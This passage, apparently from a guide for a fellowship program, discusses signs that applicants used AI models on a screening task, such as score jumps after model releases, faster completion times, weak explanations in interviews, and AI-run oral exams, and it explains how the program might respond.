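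A jump in scores after a model release is a more specific sign of model use. If 700 people submit the task before the release and 700 after it, the program could usually detect a rise of 0.15 standard deviations, which is the rise expected if 10% of applicants switch to a model that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average. People who submit late may differ anyway, so the program should compare the change with the same weeks of earlier rounds. Completion times are also worth recording. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that in unsupervised tests, students' response times on mathematics problems that AI could easily solve fell by about 12% after ChatGPT's release, relative to problems based on graphs. There was no such fall in supervised tests.

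The most serious sign is that high scorers can't explain their work. Panos Ipeirotis and Konstantinos Rizakos, who teach an AI course at New York University, began questioning students in class about their assignments. According to The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams*, many who had handed in thoughtful work couldn't explain basic decisions in it after two follow-up questions. They then had an AI conduct 36 oral exams for $15 in total (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026, *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*). At that price, a fellowship could afford to question many more people than it interviews.

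Such checks are better at showing that a test is unreliable than at showing that a particular person cheated. In an economics course at Brown University, the average score fell from 95.7 on a take-home exam to 48.8 on a supervised one, and the correlation between the two was only .06 among 59 students. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) concludes that the scores can't identify which students, if any, had cheated. In the process above, interviewers' scores for how well applicants explain the task serve the same purpose as the supervised exam. If the highest scorers on the task explain it no better than those who barely passed, the program should stop counting task scores for the rest of the round, base its decisions on the interviews and projects, and replace the task before the next round.
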